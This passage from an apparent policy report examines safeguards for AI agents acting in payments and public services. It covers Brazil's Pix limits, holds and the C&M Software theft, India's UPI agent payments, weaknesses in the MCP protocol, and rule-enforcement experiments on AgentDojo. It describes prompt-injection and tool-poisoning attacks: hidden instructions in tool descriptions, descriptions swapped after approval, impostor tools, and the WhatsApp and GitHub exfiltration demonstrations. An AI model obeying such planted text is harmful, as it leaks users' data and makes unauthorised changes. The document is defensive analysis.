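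| Settlement | Central bank | The system rejects payments above R$15,000 from certain institutions |
| Arrival | The plumber's bank | It can hold suspicious money for up to 72 hours |

Private institutions make most of these decisions because they know their customers. Beatriz's bank can tell that she never sends money at 3 a.m., while the central bank sees only a payment order from one institution to another. A bank may also cut a customer's limit, even to zero, when her phone's location service is off, according to slides that Banco Central do Brasil (2025) presented to the Pix Forum, where it consults the industry. The central bank can fine institutions that ignore its orders. The base fine is R$10,000 a day for up to 60 days, and the largest institutions can face R$200,000 a day.

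Limits can also depend on the time of day. In an early rule, Banco Central do Brasil capped payments between individuals at R$1,000 per account from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. It also told banks to wait at least 24 hours before raising a limit at a customer's request. Because of the delay, a robber with Beatriz's phone, or an agent following an injected instruction, could ask for a higher limit but could not use it that night, and by the next day she might have noticed.

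The directory has its own limits, because anyone who could query it freely could match millions of phone numbers to names. Under an annex from Banco Central do Brasil (2026), each user has an allowance of at most 1,000 tokens, which refills at two a minute, and each institution has a larger one. The institution's limit would still slow someone who posed as many different users, as Estonia's photograph thief did.

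### Holds and fraud markers

If the plumber's bank suspects the R$600 is stolen, it can hold the money when it arrives. It then has 72 hours to investigate and either return the money or release it to him. Until September 2025, the rules allowed these holds only on personal accounts, so a thief who used a company account could avoid them.

An institution that confirms a customer's fraud must reject all further Pix payments to and from that customer, except refunds. It also adds a marker to the directory, where every other institution can see it. Other banks may treat the marker as a reason for caution, but the directory blocks payments only to accounts at the bank that added the marker. A known fraudster may therefore still be able to use Pix through another bank, but one bank's mistake does not cut an innocent person off from a system that nearly everyone uses. A government that shared markers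 about suspicious agents would also have to choose whether a marker blocks an agent everywhere or only at the institution that added it.

### Getting the money back

Fraud victims can ask for their money back through the Special Return Mechanism (MED), which began in 2021. Since October 2025, every Pix app has had to include a button for making the request. The victim's bank notifies the bank that received the money, which blocks whatever remains in the account and has up to seven days to investigate under the 2026 annex. If the receiving bank confirms the fraud, it sends the money back.

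Thieves responded by moving money quickly through accounts in other people's names. The original procedure covered only the first account, which was often empty by the time the victim complained. Since 11 May 2026, a newer version of the central bank's procedure has followed the money through several accounts, as the bank confirmed in Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026). An algorithm maps where the money may have gone and notifies each bank along the way. Each bank then blocks the funds and decides whether its customer took part in the fraud. A shopkeeper who sold something to the thief in good faith keeps the payment.

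The procedure fails when a payment goes to an intermediary that collects money for others, because the system does not identify the final recipient. Fraudsters also use the procedure to make false claims against merchants, who can lose money twice. In September 2026, the central bank extended the time for contesting such a return from 30 to 80 days, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix* (2026).

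The central bank publishes exact counts of payments, such as the record 313,339,328 on 5 December 2025, but its description of MED omits the share of stolen money that victims recover. Without that figure, it is hard to know how far a refund procedure can make up for a payment that someone should have stopped.

### The theft through C&M Software

Small banks and payment companies often lack their own connection to the central bank's network. C&M Software, authorised by the central bank, provided them with one. On 30 June 2025, criminals used that connection to carry out what LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America, called the largest cybercrime in Brazil's history.

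The thieves had prepared for weeks. In May, a C&M employee ran commands that gave them remote access to C&M's systems. On 11 June, someone incorporated Monexa, which later received R$45 million of the stolen money. The rules did not yet allow precautionary holds on company accounts.

The attackers used credentials that belonged to C&M's clients. *Cyberattack on Brazil's Payment System*, an analysis by the security company Segura, explains that the fraudulent orders had valid signatures and met the settlement system's technical standards, so the system paid them at once. Limits on customers' phones did not stop the orders, because they appeared to come from the institutions themselves.

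Early reports of the losses ranged from R$400 million to R$3 billion ($72 million to $550 million), according to an August post by LACNIC (2025). The central bank's preliminary estimate was $144 million from eight institutions. One of them, BMP, said it had lost nearly $72 million and recovered about $29 million by 3 July, but police said BMP had reported a loss of $97 million. BMP therefore recovered either 40% or 30% of its money in three days, depending on which loss figure is right. This is a poor guide to what an ordinary victim can expect, since a bank with police help and a huge loss probably gets faster attention.

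The central bank maintains that nobody has ever successfully attacked its own systems. That may be true, but the institutions were still not protected, because the settlement system was working as designed when it paid the thieves. A benefits agency could face the same problem if someone stole a vendor's key and used it to obtain tokens for the vendor's customers. The agency's server might verify every call correctly and still change thousands of people's addresses.

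### Suspension and new rules

The central bank ordered C&M to suspend the affected institutions' access to its infrastructure, bne IntelliNews' *Cyber breach hits Brazil payment firm* (2025) reported. Attackers later used credentials stolen from an IT supplier's account to try to steal $130 million through Sinqia, another company that connects institutions to Pix. This time the central bank suspended the company's own access to Pix until it could show that its systems were secure, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Fintech Firm to Attempt $130 Million Theft via Pix*. Suspending a company's access is a powerful way to stop a theft, but it also stops legitimate payments through the same connection.

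In September 2025, the central bank capped single payments at R$15,000 (about $2,700) for institutions that connect through a company such as C&M and for those it had not authorised to operate. The settlement system enforces the cap automatically. Under the cap, thieves would need more than 53,000 payments to take $144 million, which gives an institution more chances to notice. But Pix handles that many payments in about 20 seconds, so someone still has to watch for small permitted payments that add up. Since December 2025, the central bank has offered institutions automatic warnings about unusual movements in their settlement accounts and has let institutions block those accounts themselves.

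The central bank had begun tightening the entry rules before the theft. In November 2024, it decided to limit Pix to institutions it had authorised and to require most of them to hold at least R$5 million in capital from January 2026. In September 2025, it moved the deadline for existing payment companies to apply for authorisation from the end of 2026 to 1 May 2026. It also made expelled institutions wait 60 months, instead of 12, before reapplying.

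The central bank, which owns Pix, changed the rules for hundreds of institutions within three months of the theft. The UK's competition authority took more than six years to get nine banks to finish their open banking work, though that work involved building an interface, which is much harder than adding a payment limit. Public ownership helped because the central bank could put the cap directly into the settlement system without waiting for each institution to change its software.

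The speed harms institutions that did nothing wrong. Few individuals send R$15,000 in one payment, but payments between businesses average roughly R$5,000, and some are far larger. A company that needs to make large payments now has a reason to choose a bank with its own connection. The central bank both sets such rules and operates the system, so no separate regulator weighs the loss of competition against the gain in security.

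### India's UPI and who owns it

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is larger than Pix. It processed 24.51 billion payments in August 2026, according to figures from its operator, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), cited in *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026). NPCI is a non-profit company owned by banks and other payment firms, some of them state-owned, and supervised by the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI). People often describe it incorrectly as a government agency or a branch of the RBI.

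UPI is therefore not publicly owned in the sense used here, but the RBI can still stop changes to it. NPCI planned to launch a standard for payments by AI agents, the Unified Agentic Protocol, at a conference in Mumbai on 10 September 2026. According to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026), the industry learned the evening before that the launch was on hold because the RBI had not cleared it. People familiar with the plan expected NPCI to spend the next few months on user protection, liability when an agent goes wrong, and rules for this kind of technology before seeking approval again.

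This is good evidence that a state can refuse a new use of a payment system without owning it. In India, unlike in Brazil, the body that wants to launch a feature has to persuade a separate body that the feature is safe.

### What an agent may spend, and who confirms it

India had already tried payments by agents. In October 2025, the payments company Razorpay announced a pilot with NPCI and OpenAI that let ChatGPT users shop at BigBasket, an online grocer. The pilot used two existing UPI features. UPI Circle lets an account holder allow someone else to pay from the account. Reserve Pay lets a customer set aside money for a specific merchant (Onmanorama, 2025). If an agent may spend only the money reserved for BigBasket, text injected into a web page cannot make the agent send that money to a thief, though it could still make the agent buy the wrong groceries.

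Accounts differ on when a person has to confirm a purchase. PYMNTS's *Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI Test Agentic Payments in India* quotes Razorpay's announcement, which describes telling an assistant to order the usual groceries without "typing a UPI PIN". Business Today (2025) reported that the agent would pay only after the user explicitly approved, and that the user could revoke its access instantly. These accounts could both be true if the customer approves the basket in the chat and never enters a PIN, but her bank would then have only the vendor's report as evidence that she agreed.

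The national protocol would go further and let agents make small payments without approval for each one. According to *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026), published shortly before the hold, customers would set rules for when and how much an agent could pay, and the system would include spending limits, identity checks and a record for audits. Banks currently let customers reserve about $105 for up to 90 days, though NPCI could change both limits for agents. Business Standard adds that the protocol would register agents and verify that each one has authority to act. The hold has delayed this common standard, but Pine Labs, a private company, has already launched a protocol that lets agents pay through UPI after a single approval.

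Two Pix features already let software make payments that a person has authorised in advance. With Pix Automático, launched in June 2025, Beatriz could authorise her gym once to collect a payment every month. She would see the recipient and the frequency before approving, and her bank would notify her when it scheduled each payment and again when it paid. Businesses collected almost 600,000 payments through Pix Automático in December 2025. The second feature, "smart transfers", moves money between accounts that belong to the same person, for example to cover an overdraft. The central bank did not design either feature for AI agents, but both would limit an agent's mistakes by fixing where the money can go. The gym could still charge too much, but Beatriz could spot this from the notification before each payment.

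India is also considering confirmation by a second person. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the RBI proposed letting bank customers nominate a trusted adult to approve transfers above an amount they choose. The bank would cancel such a transfer if the trusted person did not approve it within an hour. This would be a strong check on an agent, because even one that had taken over the customer's phone would still need someone else's approval. But the proposal excludes UPI, merchant payments and recurring mandates, the kinds of payment agents are most likely to make.

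### Why payments suit refusal rules

Every payment order states an amount and a recipient, and the system records when it arrives. A bank can check these details against a fixed rule without knowing why the customer wants to pay. The amount also gives a fair idea of how much harm a mistake could do, so small payments can go through automatically while large ones wait for a person to review them. If the bank wrongly delays a payment, the customer can usually send it later, and if it wrongly allows one, it knows the exact sum to recover. But the bank cannot tell from the amount whether a con artist persuaded the customer to pay.

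Benefits claims are harder to judge this way. Suppose a claimant's agent ticks a box saying that she lives alone. That tick could change her income by hundreds of pounds a month, but it looks the same whether it is true, false or a misunderstanding by the model. The agency would need evidence about her household to judge it. Holding the claim for a long time could also leave her without rent money. Payment-style rules would still work for some parts of the claim. For example, the agency could wait 24 hours before paying into a new bank account.

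A police report contains even less that such rules can check. The important part is usually a written account of what happened, and no field in the form shows whether it is true. A limit of one report a day might stop an agent from flooding the police, but it would also block a second report from someone whose stalker came back that evening. Holding a report for 72 hours could be dangerous if the threat is real. Accepting a false one could send officers to an innocent person's home, which can't be undone the way a mistaken payment can be returned.

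## Security flaws in MCP and what a server's owner can fix

Brazil's central bank can rely on its payment limits because it runs the system that applies them. A benefits agency can build similar limits into its MCP server, but a person's app may also connect to several other servers, and they all supply text to the same model. A flaw in any of them can change the requests the model sends to the agency.

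*Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) sorts MCP's known weaknesses by who is best placed to fix them: a server's developer, the operator of a gateway, or only the people who write the protocol. Krakauer and Schaad first ask whether a developer could write an automated test to prove that a protection works. This is possible for a check that rejects expired tokens, because the right answer is always the same, but not for a filter for hostile text, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until some version gets through. When they tried the scheme on a server that companies use to transfer files, the protections they had rated as reliable worked and those they had rated as weak failed. This is modest support, since it comes from one server and they took part in the project they were studying.

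The table asks a similar question about a state agency that owns its server and nothing else.

| Flaw | Where it arises | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in tool descriptions | The catalogue of any server the client connects to | Prevent it in its own catalogue, but nothing about others |
| Descriptions changed after approval | Later updates to any server | Prevent it on its own server, but nothing about others |
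| One server imitating or interfering with another's tools | Other servers in the same client, or a registry | Reduce the harm |
| Hostile text in returned data | Emails, web pages and the agency's own records | Reduce it in its own records, but nothing about other material |
| Over-broad credentials | The token a user grants, or the account a server uses | Prevent it for its own system |
| Compromised packages | Outside code used to build the server | Reduce it |
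| Ordinary coding faults | The server's own code | Prevent most of them and repair the rest |

OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, a list still in beta from a non-profit known for its rankings of software risks, covers most of these. It also lists missing logs, servers that staff set up without approval, and information that leaks from one user's task into another's.

### Text from other people's servers

A model decides when to use a tool by reading the tool's description. MCP sets no limit on the description's length or content. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that the software developers use to build agents passes the description to the model word for word. The software also passes on the tool's replies and the notes that explain each input, without checking either.

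The woman who moved to 14 Mill Lane might also have connected her app to a recipe server. A hidden instruction in a recipe tool's description could make the model include her claim number in its next recipe search, or ask the benefits agency to change her address again. The agency never receives the recipe server's catalogue, only a `change_address` call with her valid token, so its log looks normal. Krakauer and Schaad point out that a poisoned description also leaves no altered program file for an investigator to find. The agency's best protection is a rule that applies whatever caused the request, such as holding any second change of address within a month.

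A server can also show a harmless description when the user approves it and replace that description later. The NSA warns that the owner of a server people already trust can often change what it does without asking them again. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often servers change across all 21,643 in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address between versions, and 40.6% had done so silently, for example by rewriting the description of a server that otherwise looked the same. The study also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host while keeping their registry name.

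Most of these changes were probably innocent, because developers often rewrite descriptions and switch hosting companies. Still, servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious security warning in Kraishan's scan. But older servers, which have had more time to change, and servers with more code also had more warnings, so the silent changes may not be what makes a server risky.

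The registry does not store tool definitions, so it would not help anyone detect the most important changes. A government registry could keep a fingerprint of each approved catalogue and tell clients to stop if the catalogue no longer matches, but it would have to recheck every server. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, found that rechecking mainly the servers that had changed before would miss changes in others.

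A tool's behaviour can change even when its catalogue entry does not. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same harmless requests to 59 tools twice, a day apart, and the replies from four of them differed by more than their normal variation. Three other tools changed when the researchers reinstalled their servers with the same version numbers. A registry that approves "version 2.3" may therefore be approving software that differs slightly from one installation to the next. A state that runs its own remote server avoids part of this problem, because users connect to the state's copy and install nothing.

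Imitation is harder for an owner to deal with. According to the security company UpGuard, in February 2026 attackers cloned an MCP server for the Oura ring, a wearable health tracker, as part of a malware campaign called SmartLoader. An impostor can also give a tool the same name as a genuine one. If the recipe server offered its own `change_address`, a badly designed client might send the woman's new address there, and the model could tell her that the benefits agency had it. The agency couldn't refuse the call because it would never receive it. It can publish its official address, join a registry that clients consult, and write to claimants whenever it changes a record, so that they become suspicious if no letter arrives.

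### Flaws in the agency's own system

The agency has more influence over the text it returns, such as the free-text notes in `view_claim`. A filter would catch some of the instructions an attacker might plant there. Returning only dates, amounts and fixed codes would be safer, because they have no room for instructions. The model would then have less information about the claim, and a person would have to handle some questions.

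Credentials are also mostly within the owner's control. The agency can issue tokens for one claim and one action, check claim ownership on every call, and avoid giving its server a powerful account that someone could trick the server into misusing (the "confused deputy" problem). It can't stop the woman from giving the same app full access to her email, which an attacker might use to read the agency's letters.

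Most developers build their servers on packages, pieces of outside code that they download and update. If an attacker takes over a package, every server that uses it may run the attacker's code with the server's credentials. Older package registries have developed signing, proof of origin and automatic malware checks over about a decade, but MCP's registry still largely lacks them, as Kraishan notes. An agency can list the packages it uses, keep each one at a set version and review updates before installing them. These steps delay an attack and make it easier to trace, but the agency still depends on code it did not write.

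Ordinary coding faults are the most familiar problem and the easiest for an owner to fix. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 MCP flaws in public vulnerability records as of February 2026. Most were of high or critical severity, and most let an attacker run commands on a machine or reach files outside the permitted folder. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 flaws in 45 open-source servers. The security company Adversa AI described a 2026 example in which a server for Atlassian's workplace software did not check the file path a client supplied when uploading an attachment, so any logged-in client could read other files on the server.

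An agency can find faults like this with established tests and repair them without anyone's permission. But the counts probably exaggerate how much of the danger comes from such faults, because public records of flaws mostly list errors in code. A recipe server with a hostile description may have no such error.

### Five cases from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, researchers at the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack by connecting a client to two servers, a trusted one that could read a user's WhatsApp messages and a malicious one that they had built. According to the NSA, the malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and changed it after its second use. The new description made the client pass on the user's messages without telling the user or asking for approval. The WhatsApp server only answered requests from a client it trusted, so repairing it would not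 have removed the cause. A benefits agency would likewise be unable to prevent such an attack by repairing its own server.

Invariant Labs also demonstrated an attack through GitHub's MCP server. Users gave the server access to everything they could reach, including their private and public code. A manipulated tool could therefore copy private material into a public project, and the risk lasted as long as the user left that access in place. The tool's owner could do much more here than in the WhatsApp case, because separate permissions for each project would have blocked the copying. The benefits agency has a similar choice when a woman manages her mother's claim as well as her own. It can issue one token for both claims, or two and make the app ask for the second.

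*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's customer database that anyone on the internet could query through MCP. It held more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and could have prevented the exposure by requiring a login, but forgot to. The researchers reported the fault, which received a public identifier, but did not state how long the records were exposed. Without logins, the company would also have had trouble working out who had already seen them.

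Owners can also be attacked through the tools their programmers use. A flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers during development, let an attacker run code on the programmer's machine. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, according to the NSA, but older copies stayed vulnerable until someone updated them. A government programmer's machine may hold passwords for the live service, so an agency could lose control of even a well-built server.

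Some flaws remain unfixed after researchers publish them. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes one in GPT Researcher, a program that writes research reports, and lists the newest version at the time as affected. A person who opened a malicious web page while running the program could give an attacker control of the machine. If the attacker stole the person's benefits token from the machine, the agency could revoke the token once someone reported the theft, but it could not repair the program.

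### How many servers are vulnerable

Estimates of how common these weaknesses are vary widely, mainly because surveys cover different servers. In a survey published in May 2026, Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without authentication, 29% used a fixed key and 30.45% used OAuth, the token system that MCP recommends. Most of the open servers the researchers examined looked like tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them.

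They then tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The researchers tested only servers that let any client register itself automatically, and they had to leave out 316 that were behind strict company access controls. The result shows that openly available servers often implement OAuth badly, but it is weaker evidence about a closed server such as the Department for Business and Trade's.

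Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested live servers by sending them requests, which can reveal faults that reading the source code does not. In July 2026 he confirmed 640 servers and tested 414. He found 68 flaws serious enough to report, including one that could give an outsider access to a database. Of the tested servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth. Adversa AI's summary wrongly reports that 91.8% had no authentication, but a server without OAuth may still require a key. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers he confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later. Few government services would disappear so quickly, so many of the servers in his sample are probably unlike those a ministry would run.

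Kraishan's scan of source code gives the lowest rate. It raised a serious warning for 11.1% of the 14,353 servers whose code he could obtain. He checked a sample of the warnings by hand, and only 56% were correct. Among warnings about code that might let an attacker run commands, 7 of 42 were correct. After correcting for false alarms, he estimated that about 7.6% of servers had a serious weakness, usually a service that anyone on the network could reach without logging in. He treats this as a minimum because the scan also missed some faults.

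None of these figures is a good estimate for a government server, but they show that a registry can't assume a listed server is safe. Popularity is a weak guide to safety too, since Kraishan found that servers with more GitHub stars were only slightly less likely to have a serious warning.

### The July 2026 revision

In the version of MCP published on 28 July 2026, each request carries everything the server needs. The server no longer has to keep a record of the client's session, so any copy of the server can answer the request. This makes a busy public service easier to run, because an agency can add copies on the day benefits are paid and remove them afterwards.

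The change also stops servers from sending the client unprompted questions, which the old design allowed although the specification advised against it. A server may now send a question only while it is handling a request, so every question follows from something the user or the agent started, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers. The revision also begins to phase out sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the client's model. Both steps partly address the NSA's complaint, made two months earlier, that MCP lets servers make demands of clients in ways that create new routes for attack.

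But a server that no longer keeps a record of a conversation may have to send its notes to the client and get them back later. The security company Akamai warns against assuming that they come back unchanged. Suppose the benefits agency pauses to ask, "Change your address to 14 Mill Lane?" and gives the client a note containing the new address. A malicious client could alter the address before returning the note with the woman's "yes". The agency can prevent this by signing the note and checking the signature, or by storing the address itself. Descope, which sells login software, makes the same point about several identifiers that the protocol used to supply. Developers now have to add these protections themselves, and some will forget.

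The changes to authorization are mostly improvements to existing practice:

- Clients must check which authorization server sent a reply. This stops an attacker's login service from posing as the agency's when one client uses both.
- Clients must not reuse credentials from one authorization server at another.
- The maintainers are phasing out automatic registration, in which any client can sign itself up with an authorization server. Zhou and colleagues found flaws in it on 96.6% of the servers they tested.

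These changes will take time to have an effect. Automatic registration still works, and an authorization server does not yet have to include its name in its replies, though the maintainers expect that in a future version clients will reject replies without it. An agency can act sooner by including the name in its own server's replies and accepting only clients that use the newer form of registration.

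The revision also gives public owners more notice of change. Previously, there was no formal policy, and changes that broke existing servers could arrive without warning, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the protocol. Now at least twelve months must pass between announcing a feature's removal and removing it. That may still be too short for a government department, which can easily spend a year on the contract for an update.

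Withdrawing a tool has also become slightly more complicated, because clients may now keep a copy of a server's catalogue for a period that the server sets. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) present this in their release announcement as a way to avoid fetching the same list repeatedly. If the agency removes `change_address` because of a fault, some apps may go on offering the tool until their copies expire, so the server must also refuse calls to it.

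The revision leaves the main weakness in place. Tool descriptions are still ordinary text that the model reads alongside the user's request. Authorization is still optional, and each owner decides what to log. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) compares MCP with the early internet's protocols, which also gained security features after people had started using them. It concludes that authentication and verification are essential for MCP but unlikely to be enough. One reason is that vendors frequently replace the models, so a defence that works with one model may not work with the next.

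### Advice from national security agencies

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this would rule out letting an agent change where someone's benefit letters are sent. The UK's cybersecurity centre helped write the guidance, but it fits poorly with the UK trade department's decision to let an assistant read confidential notes about companies.

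Much of the detailed advice is still useful to a tool owner. The agencies recommend checking permission on every call, because a decision made when the agent started may be out of date by the time it acts. They also want organisations to limit agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and to verify that list regularly. They recommend that tool descriptions follow a standard format without persuasive language, since models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A public owner can easily write its descriptions this way, but it might lose calls to a private server with more persuasive ones.

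The NSA advises organisations to scan their own networks for MCP servers that nobody approved or that lack a login. Such a scan could find servers like the customer database in Zhou and colleagues' survey. The NSA also recommends filtering outgoing connections, so that an attacker who takes over a server cannot easily send records elsewhere.

### Attested admission and SMCP

MCP gives a client no standard way to learn whether it should trust a server. A security certificate shows that the client has reached the web address it asked for, but criminals can get valid certificates for their own addresses. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes an extra check before a client makes its first call.

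The server would publish a short signed statement of who runs it and how sensitive the data it handles may be. The client would check that the signer is on its own list of trusted signers and has the authority to approve that level of sensitivity. For example, a government could sign the benefits agency's statement, and the woman's app would reject an impostor without that signature. The client would also keep a list of permitted tools for each server. If the agency's server started offering `delete_claim`, the client would refuse to use it until someone added it to the list.

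This would deal well with imitation and with unexpected new tools. Metere acknowledges that it would not stop an approved server from returning hostile text or misusing a tool on the list. It also depends on the client, which the vendor writes. A client that does not support the check ignores the statement and connects as usual. Metere lists a way to withdraw individual statements as future work, so a government that signed one by mistake would have no easy way to cancel it.

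The system runs in Enclawed, Metere's own agent software. One edition blocks servers that fail the check, while the open one only warns. In Metere's tests, the software rejected all the forged statements and disguised tool names that a language model generated. Independent testers might think of attacks that he did not. He has not yet submitted the design as a standard.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMCP*, propose a larger change, the Secure Model Context Protocol. It would add a registry of verified identities for people, agents, tools and servers. Client and server would each prove their identity before exchanging anything. Every call would carry a record of who was acting, who had delegated the task and how risky it was. The server would apply detailed rules to that record and log the result.

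SMCP would give the benefits agency some things it now lacks, such as a verified agent identity. But someone would have to run the registry and decide whom to admit, and a verified agent could still follow an instruction hidden in an email. Hou and colleagues support the design with worked examples and a list matching threats to protections, which is much weaker evidence than a trial with real users.

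The July revision includes neither proposal. An agency could publish a signed statement today, but it would protect only people whose apps check for it. A government could require the check in the apps its own staff use, because it chooses those apps. It would need the vendors' agreement or a law to get the check into the apps the public uses.

### What one public gateway would put at risk

A government might try to avoid these weaknesses by putting every agency's server behind one gateway run by a skilled central team. That team could fix a flaw once instead of waiting for thirty agencies to fix it, and it could require a login on every server, which the surveys suggest many developers would forget. This would probably be an improvement for a small agency with no security staff.

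An attacker would also gain more from taking over the gateway than any server behind it. MCP does not let the gateway forward a token the woman granted for it, so it needs another credential for each agency it calls. The simplest design gives it a permanent account at every agency. Anyone who took over the gateway could then change addresses, read tax records and redirect pensions, and each agency would see valid requests from a trusted caller. Brazil had a smaller version of this problem when thieves used C&M Software's connection to steal from eight institutions at once.

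A safer gateway would hold no permanent credentials. For each task, the national login service would issue it a token valid for one person, one agency and a few minutes. An intruder could then misuse the requests passing through at the time, but could not act for people who had made none. The login service would need equally strong protection, because it could issue a token for anyone.

A gateway would also make failures spread further. Suppose the gateway and the benefits agency's server each work 99.5% of the time, the target that UK regulators set for banks' interfaces. The agency's server alone would be unavailable for about 44 hours a year. Agents going through the gateway would need both to be working, so they would lose access for about 87 hours if the two failed at different times. For about half of those hours the gateway itself would be down, and agents could not reach any other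 agency either. Letting calls skip the gateway when it failed would keep services running, but it would give attackers a reason to make it fail.

Estonia's X-Road avoids much of this because its members exchange data directly, so a short failure of the central server need not stop them. But this also means that no central body can block individual suspicious queries, and blocking them is one of the main reasons to want a gateway.

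The six agencies' guidance reflects both sides of this choice. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends central points that decide whether each action may go ahead, and overlapping protections so that no single failure compromises the whole system. It also warns that systems holding a lot of sensitive information in one place attract attackers. The NSA says that security gateways built for MCP are still immature and need particular caution with sensitive data.

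A government could follow both recommendations by letting the gateway refuse calls but not give final approval. The benefits agency would still check that the claim belonged to the woman, and would hold any second change of address made within a month. The agency would also need its own way to shut out a gateway that someone had taken over, and a phone line for claimants who had to report a move on the day of the shutdown.

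## Experiments on enforcing rules outside the model

The benefits agency's hold on a second change of address is a fixed rule that ordinary software applies to every call, without using a model. Since 2025, researchers have tested such rules by planting hostile text where an agent will read it and counting how many of the attacker's goals the agent still achieves. Most of the rules stopped nearly all the attacks. They also blocked some legitimate work, and the best results depended on information that a tool owner doesn't have.

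### What a complete check requires

Security engineers call such a check a reference monitor, a term that *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) credits to Anderson (1972). Every call must pass through it, the software it restrains must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be simple enough for someone to verify that it works.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies these requirements to agents and concludes that a rule written into the model's instructions can't meet them, because injected text may override it. A second model acting as a guard has a similar weakness because it reads text that the agent controls.

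A check outside the model may still miss some calls. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents, claimed that its check covered all 123 paths from an agent to the system. The author withdrew the claim after a later count found 59 paths, only 43 of which had the check.

A tool owner has an advantage here because, whatever other tools an agent uses, it can't change an address in the agency's database unless a request reaches the agency. The agency still has to apply the same rules to every route into that database, including any old API that staff have forgotten.

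### A short policy and three calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, set out a simple form for such rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions, and a forbidding rule also states what happens next: the software returns an error, asks a person or stops the agent. Forbidding rules come first, and the software refuses any call that no rule allows. Progent's conditions cover only the inputs of a call, but an agency could also use its own records. Its policy for `change_address` might be:

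```
forbid if the caller has no rights over the claim  -> return an error
forbid if the address changed in the last 30 days  -> ask a caseworker
allow  if the new address is in the postal register
```

Suppose the woman's token covers only her own claim. Three calls from her agent would then have three different results:

- **Permitted:** The agent asks to change her address to 14 Mill Lane. She has rights over the claim, the address hasn't changed for two years, and the postal register lists the new one.
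- **Denied:** The agent sends the same address with her mother's claim number. The first rule applies, and the agent receives an error.
- **Escalated:** Eleven days after the move, the agent asks to change her address again, to 9 Quay Street. The second rule applies, and a caseworker has to decide.

The results would be the same whatever led the agent to make each call.

Rules like these are easy to get wrong, even though they are easy to read. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn written company policies into rules. One retail policy required staff to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers. Yu and colleagues therefore added automatic tests for rules that could never work. Without those tests, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the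 5 retail rules were useless.

### Attack success with and without the rules

The usual benchmark is AgentDojo, which simulates four settings: a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service, and an office with email, calendars and files. The agent gets an ordinary task, and the benchmark hides an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read while doing it. Researchers measure how often the attack succeeds and, in separate runs without an attack, how many tasks the agent completes.

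CaMeL, an early system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone, so text that the agent reads later can't add a step. Yu and colleagues report that it stopped every attack for some models. In its main configuration, the agent completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without CaMeL. Across six configurations, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 3 to 32 percentage points. It also requires developers to rebuild the agent, a serious obstacle for a government that doesn't supply the agent.

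Progent puts a check between the agent and its tools. A second model writes rules for each task from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A logic program then tests whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If they would, someone has to approve the change. This was required for only 6% of changes, and the rest took effect automatically.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FORGE that records which messages and documents may have influenced each action. A rule can then block an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and confidential data may have influenced it.

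| System and AgentDojo setting | Who ran the test | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the rules | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, all four settings | Shi and colleagues | 39.9%, 1.0% | 79.4%, 76.3% |
| Progent, bank | Yu and colleagues | 46.5%, 5.6% | 79.2%, 62.5% |
| NOMOS, bank | Yu and colleagues | 46.5%, 0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| NOMOS, Slack | Yu and colleagues | 70.5%, 0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |
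| FORGE, AgentDojo overall | Palumbo and colleagues | 14.1%, 0.9% | 83.7%, 62.5% |

The rows aren't a fair ranking because the models differ. FORGE's starting rate is also low partly because both of its conditions repeated the user's request to the model as a reminder.

Progent held the attack success rate to 1.0% even though the researchers automatically approved every proposed expansion of the rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the changes, no attack succeeded. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

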